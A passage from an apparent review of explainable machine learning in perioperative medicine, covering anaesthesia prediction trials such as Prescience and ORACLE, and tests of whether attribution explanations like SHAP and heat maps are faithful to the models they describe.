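Lundberg and colleagues also checked whether Prescience relied on the factors that anaesthesiologists would expect. Before using the system, four anaesthesiologists listed the factors they considered most important for judging the risk of hypoxaemia, both before and during an operation. The researchers merged the answers into two rankings and compared them with the inputs that contributed most to the model's accuracy across all patients. They concluded that the rankings appeared to correspond well, a looser standard than the rank correlations in the kidney transplant study.

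Lung disease and asthma came second and fourth on the anaesthesiologists' list for the start of surgery, but neither showed up as important in the model, because the hospitals' anaesthesia records captured them poorly. The doctors were probably right about the physiology. The four doctors exposed this gap in the data by writing their lists first. Reviewers who only rated finished explanations could easily have missed it, since an input missing from the record can't appear in any explanation.

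The gap also matters when a doctor uses the system. An anaesthesiologist whose patient has severe asthma has important information that Prescience may lack, and so has good reason to put the risk higher. The explanation doesn't make it obvious whether the model had this information. If asthma is missing from the displayed factors, the model may never have received it, or may have given it little weight.

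People may not use the factors they list as important, so Lundberg and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the anaesthesiologists' unassisted risk estimates and examined which inputs it relied on. Current and recent oxygen saturation dominated Prescience's predictions during surgery. The anaesthesiologists also responded to saturation, but they seemed to give about as much weight to exhaled carbon dioxide and to peak ventilation pressure. The imitation model had only 198 and 523 training examples, so its details are uncertain. Still, the difference could be one reason why Prescience was more accurate, and it shows that an explanation can differ from doctors' habits because the habits are worse.

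It could also mean that some of Prescience's accuracy is less useful than it looks. A warning based on a saturation that is already falling adds little to what the anaesthesiologist can see on the monitor. Lundberg and colleagues sensibly based their estimate of a rise from 15% to 30% on events anticipated while saturation was still at least 95%.

Predictions at the start of surgery depended heavily on which of the two hospitals the patient was in. One is a major trauma centre, whose injured patients are more prone to hypoxaemia. The hospital was a proxy for facts about the patient that the model didn't yet have, and it stopped mattering once measurements from the operation became available. An anaesthesiologist might reasonably reject "hospital" as a reason for a patient's risk, even though it accurately described how the model made its prediction. Using the hospital as a predictor would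 also be useless or misleading at a third hospital.

Low exhaled carbon dioxide is a different case, because it turned out to be important in the model and the explanation came afterwards. The paper suggests inadequate ventilation or a blocked airway in one place, and chronic lung disease, overly fast ventilation and underlying critical illness in others. Any of these might be true, but when experts can think of this many reasons for one finding, the fact that they can explain it is weak evidence that the model has learned anything physiological.

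### The recovery-room experiment

Palla and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on Prescience, ran a similar experiment with their model of low blood pressure in the recovery room. They recruited nine anaesthesiologists with more than two years' experience at consultant level, four from one hospital and five from another. None of the study's investigators took part in the test. Each anaesthesiologist judged the same 192 records, which the researchers drew at random but in fixed proportions, so that one patient in three became hypotensive. The sample therefore had about 64 hypotensive patients, instead of the roughly 23 expected at the usual rate.

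For each record, the anaesthesiologist first estimated the probability of hypotension in steps of ten percentage points, then gave a second estimate after seeing the model's predicted risk and its top five factors. The anaesthesiologists' average AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.74 (a gain of 0.067, 95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.11), while the model alone reached 0.82. The statistical method treated both the doctors and the cases as samples from larger groups, so this gain is more reliable than Prescience's, though smaller.

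On average, the anaesthesiologists' second estimates were 2.5 percentage points higher than their first. Some participants made large adjustments, but most adjustments were small. The scale probably contributed, because it only allowed steps of 10 percentage points, so a doctor who wanted to move from 20% to 24% had to stay at 20% or go to 30%. It also meant that many patients received the same estimate, which slightly disadvantages the doctors in any comparison with a model that can give 23.7%.

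With Prescience, the doctors closed 70% of the gap between their own AUROC and the model's for predictions at the start of surgery, and 80% for predictions about the next five minutes. In the recovery-room study, the doctors closed a little under half. One likely reason is anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number one has already committed to. The recovery-room doctors gave their own estimate before they saw the model's, and Palla and colleagues acknowledge that this may have anchored them. In the Prescience experiment, the doctors saw the record and the prediction together and gave a single answer.

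Because each doctor gave two estimates for every case, the study could compare their estimates before and after they saw the model's output. But no doctors revised their estimates without seeing that output, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the case again. This effect was probably small, since the doctors received no other new information.

Palla and colleagues also told the participants that 12% of patients in the training data had become hypotensive, although the rate in the test was 33%. A doctor who relied on the 12% figure would have given estimates that were too low overall. This wouldn't affect the AUROC if every estimate were low by a similar amount, but it is another reason not to conclude much from the average change of 2.5 points.

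### When the doctor and the model disagreed

After the predictions, all nine anaesthesiologists answered a short questionnaire, and the researchers interviewed four of them. The doctors were broadly positive. Several thought the risk score might change what they did when handing a patient over to the recovery-room nurses, such as asking for closer monitoring or writing an order for extra fluid in advance. One thought it would most help nurses who were less experienced or hadn't had time to read the chart. Another said that a prediction of hypotension alone wouldn't be enough to start a conversation about an intensive-care bed.

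Most of these uses require only the predicted risk. A nurse can measure blood pressure more often without knowing why the model predicts that it will fall. The reasons matter more for treatment, because fluid helps a patient who has bled but not necessarily one whose pressure is low for another reason.

The interviews also showed that the anaesthesiologists trusted the model more when it agreed with their own judgement, but thought it most valuable when it warned of a risk they had missed. These preferences conflict because a model can't do both for the same patient. An explanation is supposed to resolve the conflict by letting a surprised doctor check whether the warning reflects a real risk.

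One of the five themes Palla and colleagues identified in these interviews is that a list of top-ranked factors is not enough for clinicians to understand why the model disagrees with them. One anaesthesiologist considered the factors and how much weight they seemed to carry, but said that this "did not get me closer to confidence one way or the other". The doctor was left unsure whether to abandon their own estimate or ignore the model.

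The model's inputs all came from the patient's record, and the doctor had just read a version of that record, so a list headed by type of operation, sex and low diastolic pressure contained nothing new. Disagreement is usually about how much those facts should count. A ranking shows how much they affected the model's prediction, but gives no reason to think the prediction is right. The doctors said they wanted a different kind of information. The same anaesthesiologist wished for more detail about how the developers had built the model and how much data they had used, and another wanted to see the data and peer review. Both were asking about the model's track record, so it would probably have been more useful to tell them how often the model had been right about patients like this one when an anaesthesiologist disagreed.

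Another complaint was about how the outcome was defined. One anaesthesiologist found that the model overpredicted minor hypotension in teenagers and younger women, whose blood pressure is often harmlessly low. The predictions may have been correct, because the developers applied the same 65 mmHg threshold to everyone, and a healthy young woman's blood pressure may well fall below that. Sex was the second most important input, and Palla and colleagues describe the strong influence of female sex as unexpected. An explanation that lists "female" for such a patient could be accurate and even seem reasonable, although the patient wouldn't need treatment.

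These findings come from only four interviews, so they are ideas to follow up rather than measurements, but a larger group in St Louis asked for something similar. In *Integrating machine learning predictions for perioperative risk management*, Abraham, Bartek and colleagues (2023) showed 17 anaesthesiologists, surgeons, nurses and intensive-care physicians displays of predicted complications and their risk factors. The clinicians found the displays valuable for planning care after surgery. Their suggested improvements included ways to build trust in the models and information on which risks they could modify and how.

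### Prediction and explanation arrived together

In both experiments, the doctors who had help saw the predicted risk and the factors together, and the comparison was with no help. Neither experiment therefore measured how much the explanation added to the prediction.

The model's prediction alone, without the explanation, could have produced the whole improvement. An anaesthesiologist who never read the factors and moved every estimate halfway towards the model's would usually rank patients better than before, because the model ranks them better than the doctor does. The reported AUROCs don't show whether the anaesthesiologists did this or studied every factor and changed their minds only when the reasons were good.

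The factors could also have made the doctors' judgments worse. An anaesthesiologist who saw a surprising factor, such as the hospital's name, might have dismissed a correct prediction that they would otherwise have followed, or they might have accepted a bad prediction because the list of factors looked sensible. The factors' added effect in these studies could be positive, negative or zero. A third condition, showing the risk without the factors, would have allowed the researchers to estimate it. With replayed records, this would have required little more than additional doctors' time.

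Lundberg and colleagues nonetheless describe their result as an improvement due to "interpretable" risks, and Palla and colleagues conclude that the risk score and list of factors enhanced clinicians' predictions. Both statements are accurate about the risk scores and explanations together, but readers can easily take them to mean that the explanations themselves improved clinicians' predictions.

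### Periop ORACLE

Periop ORACLE, a randomised trial at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis, tested whether the benefit seen in the replay experiments holds in a working hospital. In the hospital's telemedicine unit, the Anesthesiology Control Tower, clinicians reviewed the records of patients undergoing surgery elsewhere in the building and could send advice to the operating theatre. For the trial, a computer randomly assigned each review to be done with or without a display from two models, one predicting death within 30 days and the other acute kidney injury within seven days.

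The trial's display included explanations as well as predictions, according to *Protocol for the perioperative outcome risk assessment with computer learning enhancement* (Fritz, King and colleagues, 2022). Summaries of the trial don't make this clear, and the registration, listed in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Perioperative Outcome Risk Assessment With Computer Learning Enhancement (ORACLE)*, mentions only the predicted likelihood of each complication. The display gave the probability of each outcome, such as a 4.5% chance of kidney injury, and listed the features that contributed most, with their Shapley values. Clinicians could also open a fact sheet on each model's accuracy, which is closer to what the Seattle anaesthesiologists had wanted. The designers left out confidence intervals because most clinicians in their focus groups said they would find them overwhelming.

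ORACLE also tested the prediction and explanation together. According to the protocol, the comparison group had no display because this is closer to current practice than giving them some other aid. That is a good reason when deciding whether to install the display, but the trial can't show what the Shapley values contributed.

*Effect of machine learning models on clinician prediction of postoperative complications* (2024) reports results for 5,071 patients assessed by 89 anaesthesiologists and nurse anaesthetists. The clinicians placed each patient in one of five risk categories, from very low to very high. The trial measured their agreement with the models using weighted kappa, which counts neighbouring categories as a smaller disagreement than distant ones. Clinicians who never saw the models' output still agreed with it moderately well, but the display clearly increased agreement. For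 kidney injury, weighted kappa was 0.54 without the display and 0.79 with it, and for death it was 0.62 and 0.75.

Their accuracy changed much less.

| Task | Clinicians alone | With prediction and factors | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescience, whole operation | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Prescience, next five minutes | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Recovery-room hypotension | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| ORACLE, kidney injury | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.90 on earlier patients |
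| ORACLE, death | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.91 on earlier patients |

The difference in AUROC between the groups was 0.046 for kidney injury (95% confidence interval −0.003 to 0.091) and 0.013 for death (−0.070 to 0.097). Neither difference was statistically significant.

The published abstract concludes that machine learning assistance did not improve clinicians' performance. The preprint, *Effect of Machine Learning on Anaesthesiology Clinician Prediction of Postoperative Complications* (2024), reports the same AUROCs but concludes more carefully that performance "was not statistically significantly different". The preprint's wording is better, because the interval for kidney injury includes both zero and 0.07, which Fritz and colleagues had set in the protocol as the smallest difference in AUROC that would matter clinically. The estimate of 0.046 is about two-thirds of the gain in the recovery-room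 study, and the two intervals overlap heavily. The ORACLE results are therefore compatible with a modest real benefit in predicting kidney injury. They show very little about predicting death, because only 98 patients died and the interval runs from a meaningful harm to a meaningful benefit.

The trial was less informative than its size suggests, partly because its planners used an optimistic assumption to calculate how many patients they needed. They assumed that clinicians with the display would predict about as well as the models, but in both Seattle studies, assisted doctors had predicted less well than the model.

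Even so, clinicians agreed closely with the kidney model but gained little from it, which is puzzling. *Advancing Perioperative Medicine With AI*, a review of AI in surgical care, attributes the result to clinicians anchoring to their own predictions. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the rise in kappa from 0.54 to 0.79, although anchoring may explain why clinicians didn't move even closer to the model. Alternatively, the model may have been less accurate on the trial's patients than on the earlier ones, which would have made following it less helpful. The five risk categories may also have hidden some improvement, because two patients rated "high risk" count as tied even if the display helped the clinician tell them apart.

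ORACLE differed from the replay studies in other ways. Its clinicians were doing their normal work, and the outcomes might be days or weeks away. Its main analysis also kept each review in its assigned group even if the clinician hadn't opened the display, which would reduce any measured benefit. This is the right way to estimate what a hospital would gain from installing such a system, because some of its staff won't look at it either.

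### Effects on patients

A better prediction helps a patient only if someone acts on it and the action works. ORACLE took place within a larger trial, TECTONICS, which tested whether the telemedicine unit improved patients' outcomes. *Effect of telemedicine support for intraoperative anaesthesia care on postoperative outcomes* (King, Fritz and colleagues, 2025) reports that between July 2019 and January 2023 the researchers randomly assigned operating rooms to the unit's support (35,302 patients) or usual care (36,625 patients).

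The results were almost identical with and without telemedicine support. In each group, 1.8% of patients died within 30 days and 3.2% had respiratory failure. Kidney injury affected 7.0% of patients with support and 7.1% without. Among the patients assessed for delirium in intensive care, 32.6% with support and 32.1% without had it.

The trial compared having the whole telemedicine service with not having it, so it didn't isolate the effect of explanations, or even of predictions. The service's clinicians also reviewed only 11,812 of the 35,302 cases (about a third) and delivered alerts for 2,044 (6%), so a substantial benefit to those few patients could disappear in the average. Still, given King and colleagues' result, we can't safely assume that giving anaesthesia staff more information about risk will lead to fewer complications. An explanation has to work through the same steps as an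 alert, plus one more, before it can affect the patient.

Wang and colleagues searched the anaesthesia literature up to March 2026 and found no prospective trial that tested the effect of adding an explanation. Their argument for explanations is largely that they are useful. An anaesthesiologist can't tell what to change from a 78% probability of low blood pressure after the start of anaesthesia, but a list that includes the propofol dose and the patient's blood pressure beforehand gives them somewhere to begin. Wang and colleagues describe the listed factors as starting points for reasoning, not instructions.

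Wang and colleagues' own examples show that anaesthesiologists will use a system without explanations if there is evidence that it works. The Hypotension Prediction Index, a commercial system that warns of low blood pressure during surgery, runs on an undisclosed algorithm. But in randomised trials it has reduced the total time patients spend with low blood pressure, and many centres use it daily. Another example is the bispectral index, a long-established score of how deeply a patient is anaesthetised. Wang and colleagues suggest that the lack of explanation probably contributes to the uneven adoption of the Hypotension Prediction Index, but that is conjecture. The bispectral index's failures are a better argument for explanations. Ketamine can raise the score, for example, and electrical activity from muscles can distort it. Clinicians had to discover such problems by experience because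 they couldn't inspect the calculation.

Wang and colleagues propose a trial that would randomly assign patients to standard assessment, the prediction alone, or the prediction with an explanation. It would measure outcomes such as low blood pressure, lung complications and length of stay. They also propose intermediate measures, including how often anaesthesiologists change the propofol dose for high-risk patients. If patients don't benefit, these measures could show whether that was because anaesthesiologists didn't change their care or because the changes didn't help.

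Such a trial would have to be large. ORACLE compared the whole package with nothing in about 5,000 patients, and the difference of 0.046 could not be distinguished from zero. If the explanation were responsible for half of that difference, a trial would need roughly four times as many patients to detect its share with the same certainty. Replaying records is an easier way to begin, because every doctor can judge every patient.

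Researchers at UCSF are preparing a large three-group trial of a model that predicts kidney injury, *Prediction of Acute Kidney Injury (AKI) After Surgery*. They plan to randomise between 75 and 100 anaesthesiologists, who will treat about 25,500 patients. The first group won't see the model's risk score. The second will see the score with a standing recommendation to follow guidelines for protecting the kidneys, and the third will also get an alert that interrupts them when a patient is at high risk. The main outcome is the change in creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, over the first day or two after surgery. Comparing the second and third groups will show whether the interruption helps, but the trial isn't designed to test the effect of adding an explanation to the score.

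## Why a plausible explanation may not be a faithful one

Prescience's display listed low tidal volume as one reason for a high risk of hypoxaemia. Most anaesthesiologists would accept this explanation because breaths that are too small are a well-known cause of low oxygen, and they would accept it just as readily if the model had ignored tidal volume.

### Jacovi and Goldberg's argument

An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it reflects the model's reasoning. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) makes the best-known case for judging the two separately. The paper is about programs that process language, but clinical researchers have since adopted the distinction, for example in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026). Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't tell by inspection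 whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to tell wouldn't need the explanation. A panel that rates explanations is therefore measuring plausibility.

Jacovi and Goldberg object to scoring explanations against experts' marks because the marks show what the model should have used. A model that makes a mistake may have used something else, and a faithful explanation has to show that. By this standard, the guideline-based electrocardiogram study by Gumpfer and colleagues measured plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg also list the paper that introduced SHAP among the works that conflate plausibility with faithfulness.

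Even a trial in which explanations improved clinicians' decisions would not prove that the explanations were faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its answers by highlighting words in a text. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights than without them, because they would distrust any answer with highlighted punctuation. Yet the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. The example is far-fetched, but a milder version could easily occur in a hospital if, for instance, heat maps happened to look tidier on easy cases.

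People can still test a model. A doctor who changes the tidal volume on the screen and watches the predicted risk is running an experiment, and the result doesn't depend on what the doctor thinks of the explanation.

An explanation can have either quality without the other, which gives four combinations:

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Names low blood pressure, and the model relied on low blood pressure | Names low tidal volume, but the model relied on the hospital code |
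| Implausible | Names the number of vital-sign recordings, and the model relied on that number | Highlights the flat line between heartbeats, but the model relied on the spike |

A clinician who sees only the explanation can judge whether it is plausible but not whether it is faithful, which can lead to two kinds of mistake. A cardiologist who sees the flat line highlighted may reject a correct diagnosis when only the explanation method is at fault. Jin, Li and colleagues (2022) point out this danger in *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis*. An anaesthesiologist who reads "low tidal volume" may adjust the ventilator and wrongly believe that the cause of the warning has gone.

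Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a decision depends on it. Their example is a judge who reads the reasons for a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. Written reasons from language models pose the same risk. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), only 19.2% of the symptoms that clinical models cited had driven the answer.

### Removing inputs, keeping inputs and scrambling the model

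Researchers usually test faithfulness by changing something and recording what happens to the output or to the explanation. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for language models, introduced two widely used measures. Write $x$ for the patient's record, $s(x)$ for the predicted risk and $R$ for the inputs that the explanation names. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=s(x)-s(x_{\setminus R})\qquad\qquad \text{sufficiency}=s(x)-s(x_{R})$$

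Here $x_{\setminus R}$ is the record with the named inputs removed, and $x_R$ is the record with only those inputs kept. If the model depended on the named inputs, removing them should lower the risk a lot, so high comprehensiveness is good. If those inputs were enough to produce the prediction, keeping only them should leave the risk nearly unchanged, so low sufficiency is good, although the name suggests the opposite.

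Suppose a model gives a patient a 62% risk of hypoxaemia, and the explanation attributes this to low tidal volume. A tester changes only the tidal volume, setting it to a normal value, and the predicted risk is still 60%. The tester then restores the tidal volume and changes the hospital code to another hospital's, and the risk falls to 35%. In the keep-only test, the tester sets every input but one to a typical value. The model predicts a risk of 14% when only the low tidal volume is kept, and 41% when only the hospital code is kept.

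| Input | Risk without it | Comprehensiveness | Risk with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low tidal volume | 60% | 2 points | 14% | 48 points |
| Hospital code | 35% | 27 points | 41% | 21 points |

A clinician would accept the explanation, but it fails both tests. The hospital code contributed far more to the 62% than the low tidal volume did. The low tidal volume may still be a danger to this patient, and correcting it may be good medicine, but it isn't why the model predicted a high risk. A clinician who finds the explanation convincing has therefore learned nothing about whether to believe the prediction.

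Most explanations rank many inputs instead of naming one. Testers then remove the top input, the top two, the top three and so on, and average the falls in the prediction:

$$\text{AOPC}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[s(x)-s(x_{\setminus S_k})\bigr]$$

$S_k$ is the set of the $k$ highest-ranked inputs. AOPC stands for area over the perturbation curve, and a higher value means the ranking puts the influential inputs nearer the top.

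The scrambling test changes the model and leaves the patient alone. A network's weights are the numbers it learned in training. An explanation of what the network learned should therefore change if someone replaces them with random ones. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced the test and illustrates it with a model that has only two inputs, $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. A method that explains this model by its sensitivity to each input returns $(w_1,w_2)$, so new weights automatically give a new explanation. For a large network, testers compute the correlation between the two maps,

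$$\rho=\operatorname{corr}\bigl(E(x;\theta),\,E(x;\theta')\bigr)$$

where $E$ is the explanation, $\theta$ the trained weights and $\theta'$ the random ones. A $\rho$ near zero is a pass. Some well-known methods failed: *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) names guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. The reason such maps fool people is that they can resemble the output of an edge detector, as *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) notes. An edge detector applied to a chest film would neatly trace the ribs and the heart without any model at all.

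Passing is weak evidence of faithfulness, though. A method that used the weights only to seed a random-number generator would pass perfectly.

The test can also fail a method unfairly. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the task: guided backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects and only one determined the label. This is likely because almost any map of a single-object image will highlight that object, whatever the weights are. A high correlation after scrambling the weights is therefore a warning sign, and a much stronger one if it persists on images with several objects.

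### Heat maps under test, from 2022 to 2026

Jin and colleagues ran an early large test in medicine, covering 16 heat-map methods and two kinds of scan. One model graded gliomas (a type of brain tumour) on magnetic resonance images, and another diagnosed knee injuries. The researchers removed image regions from the most to the least important according to each map and recorded how fast the model's performance fell. They repeated this with a randomly shuffled copy of the map and calculated the difference in area under the two performance curves. A difference of zero means the heat map was no better than its shuffled copy.

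The best methods scored about 0.5 on the gliomas, but every method tested scored between −0.05 and zero on the knees. The methods' rankings on the two tasks were only weakly correlated (a rank correlation of 0.24, which was not statistically significant), so a developer who chose the method that scored best on brain scans would have had no reason to expect it to work on knees.

Jin and colleagues also generated brain scans with artificial tumours, and confirmed that a model trained on them relied on just one of the four types of image in each scan. Comparing a map with the tumour's outline did test faithfulness here, because the researchers knew what the model was using. Guided backpropagation did best, even though it had failed the scrambling test. On average, 49% of its heat on that image fell inside the tumour, compared with 2% for GradCAM.

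*Signal or noise?* (Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of conflict in a much larger evaluation of electrocardiogram networks. The team used 873,710 recordings from Utrecht, each condensed to one representative heartbeat. For each of nine diagnoses, they trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights, then applied 12 attribution methods to all 90 networks. The networks' average AUROC was above 0.95 for every diagnosis, so poor predictions can't explain the bad attribution maps.

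For the removal test, Arends and colleagues took the 1% of data points with the highest attribution and replaced them with values interpolated from their neighbours plus a little noise. They repeated this 30 times. For the scrambling test, they took one network, trained to detect atrial fibrillation, and randomised it layer by layer.

| Method | AUROC after altering 30% of the points | Correlation after scrambling |
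|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | about 0.50 | did not reach zero |
| Saliency | about 0.65 | did not reach zero |
| DeepLiftSHAP | about 0.65 | near zero |
| GradCAM | 0.92 | near zero |

SmoothGrad, which averages the network's sensitivity to each point over many slightly noisy copies of the recording, did best at finding points that mattered. But part of its map remained even after everything the network had learned was erased. GradCAM's maps did depend on what the network had learned, but the network still diagnosed well after losing the nearly one-third of the recording that GradCAM ranked most important. SmoothGrad's maps may mix real information about the network with the shape of the heartbeat, while GradCAM's may be too coarse to pick out the points that matter. Either way, a developer who ran only one of the tests could have approved a method that would have failed the other.

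Arends and colleagues head part of their discussion "Attribution methods are not faithful to model behaviour", which is too strong for these results. Altering the points SmoothGrad chose reduced a network with an AUROC above 0.95 to guessing, so SmoothGrad must have found something the network relied on. Some of that drop may come from the alteration itself, since replacing 30% of any recording is likely to reduce performance. *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification* allows for this by testing random heat maps as well. Removing the top 20% of features cut the network's confidence by 42.6%, compared with 12.4% for random attributions.

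Jacovi and Goldberg anticipated such verdicts. An explanation approximates a complicated model, so it loses information, and someone can always find a case where it is wrong. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and want researchers to report how faithful a method is for particular models and kinds of input. On that view, the useful finding from Utrecht is how much the 12 methods differed.

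The Utrecht team also compared the maps from networks that differed only in their random starting weights. For most methods the average correlation was between 0.41 and 0.65, with SmoothGrad highest at 0.82 and Guided GradCAM lowest at 0.29. Each map might still be faithful to its own network because, as Arends and colleagues acknowledge, networks with different starting weights can arrive at different and equally valid solutions. The differences between the maps would count against their faithfulness if models with the same predictions had to reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this assumption behind many faithfulness tests but don't endorse it.

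*Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons* (2026) has the same ambiguity. The predictions of three lung-scan models correlated above 0.99, while their explanations correlated below 0.26. The paper concludes that the models relied on different parts of the image. That may be right, but it used only one explanation method, LIME, so unstable explanations could have produced some of the gap. Both studies do imply that nobody should treat a heat map from a single network as a discovery about the disease.

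### Plausibility and faithfulness scored side by side

Few studies measure both faithfulness and plausibility for the same explanations. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, from November 2026, did so for five models built on intensive-care records to predict death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and a stay of more than a week. It measured faithfulness by AOPC, and plausibility by an AUROC for picking out the measurements that SOFA, the organ-failure score, counts as severe.

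These are the results for one of the five models, called STraTS, averaged over the tasks and two databases:

| Explanation method | Faithfulness (AOPC) | Plausibility (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| TSR | 0.071 | 0.595 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.067 | 0.577 |
| Dynamask | 0.034 | 0.494 |
| WinIT | 0.032 | 0.621 |
| The paper's own method | 0.016 | 0.536 |
| Attention weights | 0.016 | 0.551 |
| Random | 0.007 | 0.502 |

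WinIT gave the most plausible explanations, but its faithfulness score (AOPC) was less than half that of TSR, which scored highest. Dynamask was about as faithful as WinIT, but its explanations were no more plausible than random numbers. Plausibility and faithfulness are somewhat related, since TSR and Integrated Gradients scored well above random attributions on both. But plausibility is a poor guide to which method to use, because a hospital that relied on it would have picked WinIT over the more faithful TSR.

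The paper's own method did worst on STraTS. It had the highest AOPC on the other four models, but on one of them WinIT had the highest plausibility (0.611) despite an AOPC of 0.030, against 0.076 for the paper's method. Attention weights, which come from inside the model, did no better than the paper's method on STraTS and worse on the other models that had them. This supports another of Jacovi and Goldberg's warnings, that a claim that a model is readable by design needs testing like any other claim.

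The plausibility scores are all low, and SOFA is a crude stand-in for a clinician, a limitation noted in the paper. An experiment on the paper's own method gives stronger evidence. The method groups measurements into concepts, each covering a certain period and mostly one organ system. Removing the parts that impose this grouping hardly changed faithfulness, but it reduced the share of a concept's content that belonged together clinically from 91.9% to 36.9%. So developers can make an explanation much easier for a doctor to read without making it much more faithful.

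### Impossible patients and missing data

Like the Shapley calculation, removal tests must replace whatever they remove with another value. Setting the tidal volume to zero would describe a patient who isn't breathing but has normal oxygen and normal exhaled carbon dioxide. If the predicted risk then jumps, the model may only be reacting to a strange record. Gumpfer and colleagues avoided such tests because of this worry. A dishonest developer could also exploit the problem. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, cites work showing that SHAP and LIME, which also alter inputs, can miss a model's bias if the model behaves differently on unnatural records.

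The time-series study tried three ways of removing a measurement: deleting it, substituting the median of all patients, and substituting the same patient's nearest reading in time. Its main results use the third because that gives the most realistic records. But if a patient's blood pressure has been low all night, replacing one low reading with the next changes almost nothing, so the test will make the low pressure look unimportant.

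This objection casts much more doubt on small differences between methods than on large ones. It also matters less when the altered record describes a patient who could exist. In the worked example, a patient with a normal tidal volume and the same patient in another hospital are both realistic, so unrealistic records can't easily explain the gap between 2 and 27 points. For other cases, random attributions tested with the same kind of alterations provide a baseline.

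### Measurements that stand in for one another

When measurements are correlated, attribution methods can divide credit among them almost arbitrarily. The removal test can also mislead, by suggesting that none of them matters. If the lowest pressure and the mean pressure carry the same information, the model can still use one when the other is removed.

Predictions close to 0% or 100% make this worse. In Delaunay's example, two cues support a prediction. Removing one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, a considerable loss of evidence, but the probability only falls from 0.989 to 0.943. Someone who looked at the probability would conclude that the cue hardly mattered.

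This objection could apply to the worked example. The 62% prediction isn't near either end of the scale, but the model may also have received breathing rate, airway pressure and exhaled carbon dioxide, which are all related to tidal volume. The tester should set the whole group to normal values together. If the risk stays near 60%, the explanation was wrong. If it falls to 30%, "poor ventilation" was a fair description of what drove the prediction, although tidal volume in particular wasn't necessary. The objection doesn't invalidate claims about groups of related measurements, but a ranking within a group means very little.

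### Attribution methods that disagree

Different explanation methods often give different reasons for the same prediction. *Position* (2026) summarises earlier work in which LIME, a version of SHAP and Integrated Gradients frequently contradicted one another on four real datasets. For text, *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) found the most agreement between SHAP and LIME, which work in similar ways, but on average 31% of the words named by either method were named by both. Agreement also tended to be lower when the model was less confident, which is when a reader would most want a reliable explanation.

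Hospital records show the same thing. *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed Using EMR*, by Brankovic, Huang and colleagues, compared SHAP, regression coefficients, and Deep Taylor decomposition, which traces a neural network's output back to its inputs. The top five factors for deterioration on an adult ward in Brisbane were as follows.

| Rank | SHAP | Deep Taylor decomposition |
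|---|---|---|
| 1 | Length of stay | Level of consciousness |
| 2 | Oxygen saturation | Oxygen flow rate |
| 3 | Systolic blood pressure | Number of measured events |
| 4 | Number of recorded vital signs | Number of recorded vital signs |
| 5 | Lowest oxygen saturation | Oxygen saturation |

Only two of the five factors are on both lists. A ward doctor could find either list sensible, so asking the doctor wouldn't settle which one to display.

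Brankovic and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to correlated inputs. Their comparison also varies both the method and the model, since the regression coefficients and the Deep Taylor results describe different models, which may have used different factors. The Utrecht study avoids this problem by applying all 12 methods to the same networks, and correlations between different families of methods were still uniformly low. Arends and colleagues point out that the families measure different quantities. A method that measures how the output would respond to a tiny change in the signal needn't agree with one that compares the whole signal with a reference.

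One method may therefore be right even when others disagree with it, but the heading "reasons for this prediction" overstates what is known unless the developer has tested that method on that model. Agreement is mildly reassuring. In Brisbane, for example, all three methods ranked previous admissions highest for predicting a child's readmission.

### Faithfulness tests that disagree

The tests themselves can also conflict. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness "an open validation problem" because conclusions vary with the measure. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, constructed a case in which three measures give three different winners. Besides comprehensiveness and sufficiency, they used infidelity, which treats the attributions as forecasts of how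 the output will change:

$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi\cdot I-[\,s(x)-s(x-I)\,]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

$\phi$ is the list of attributions and $I$ is a random change to the inputs. The bracket on the right is how far the score actually falls, so infidelity is the average squared error of the fall predicted from the attributions, and lower is better.

The model has four inputs and a score of 20. Removing the inputs one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1, but removing the third and fourth together lowers it by 19, because each compensates for the loss of the other. The comparison covers three explanations and uses the two highest-ranked inputs of each to measure comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

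| Attributions | Top two inputs | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

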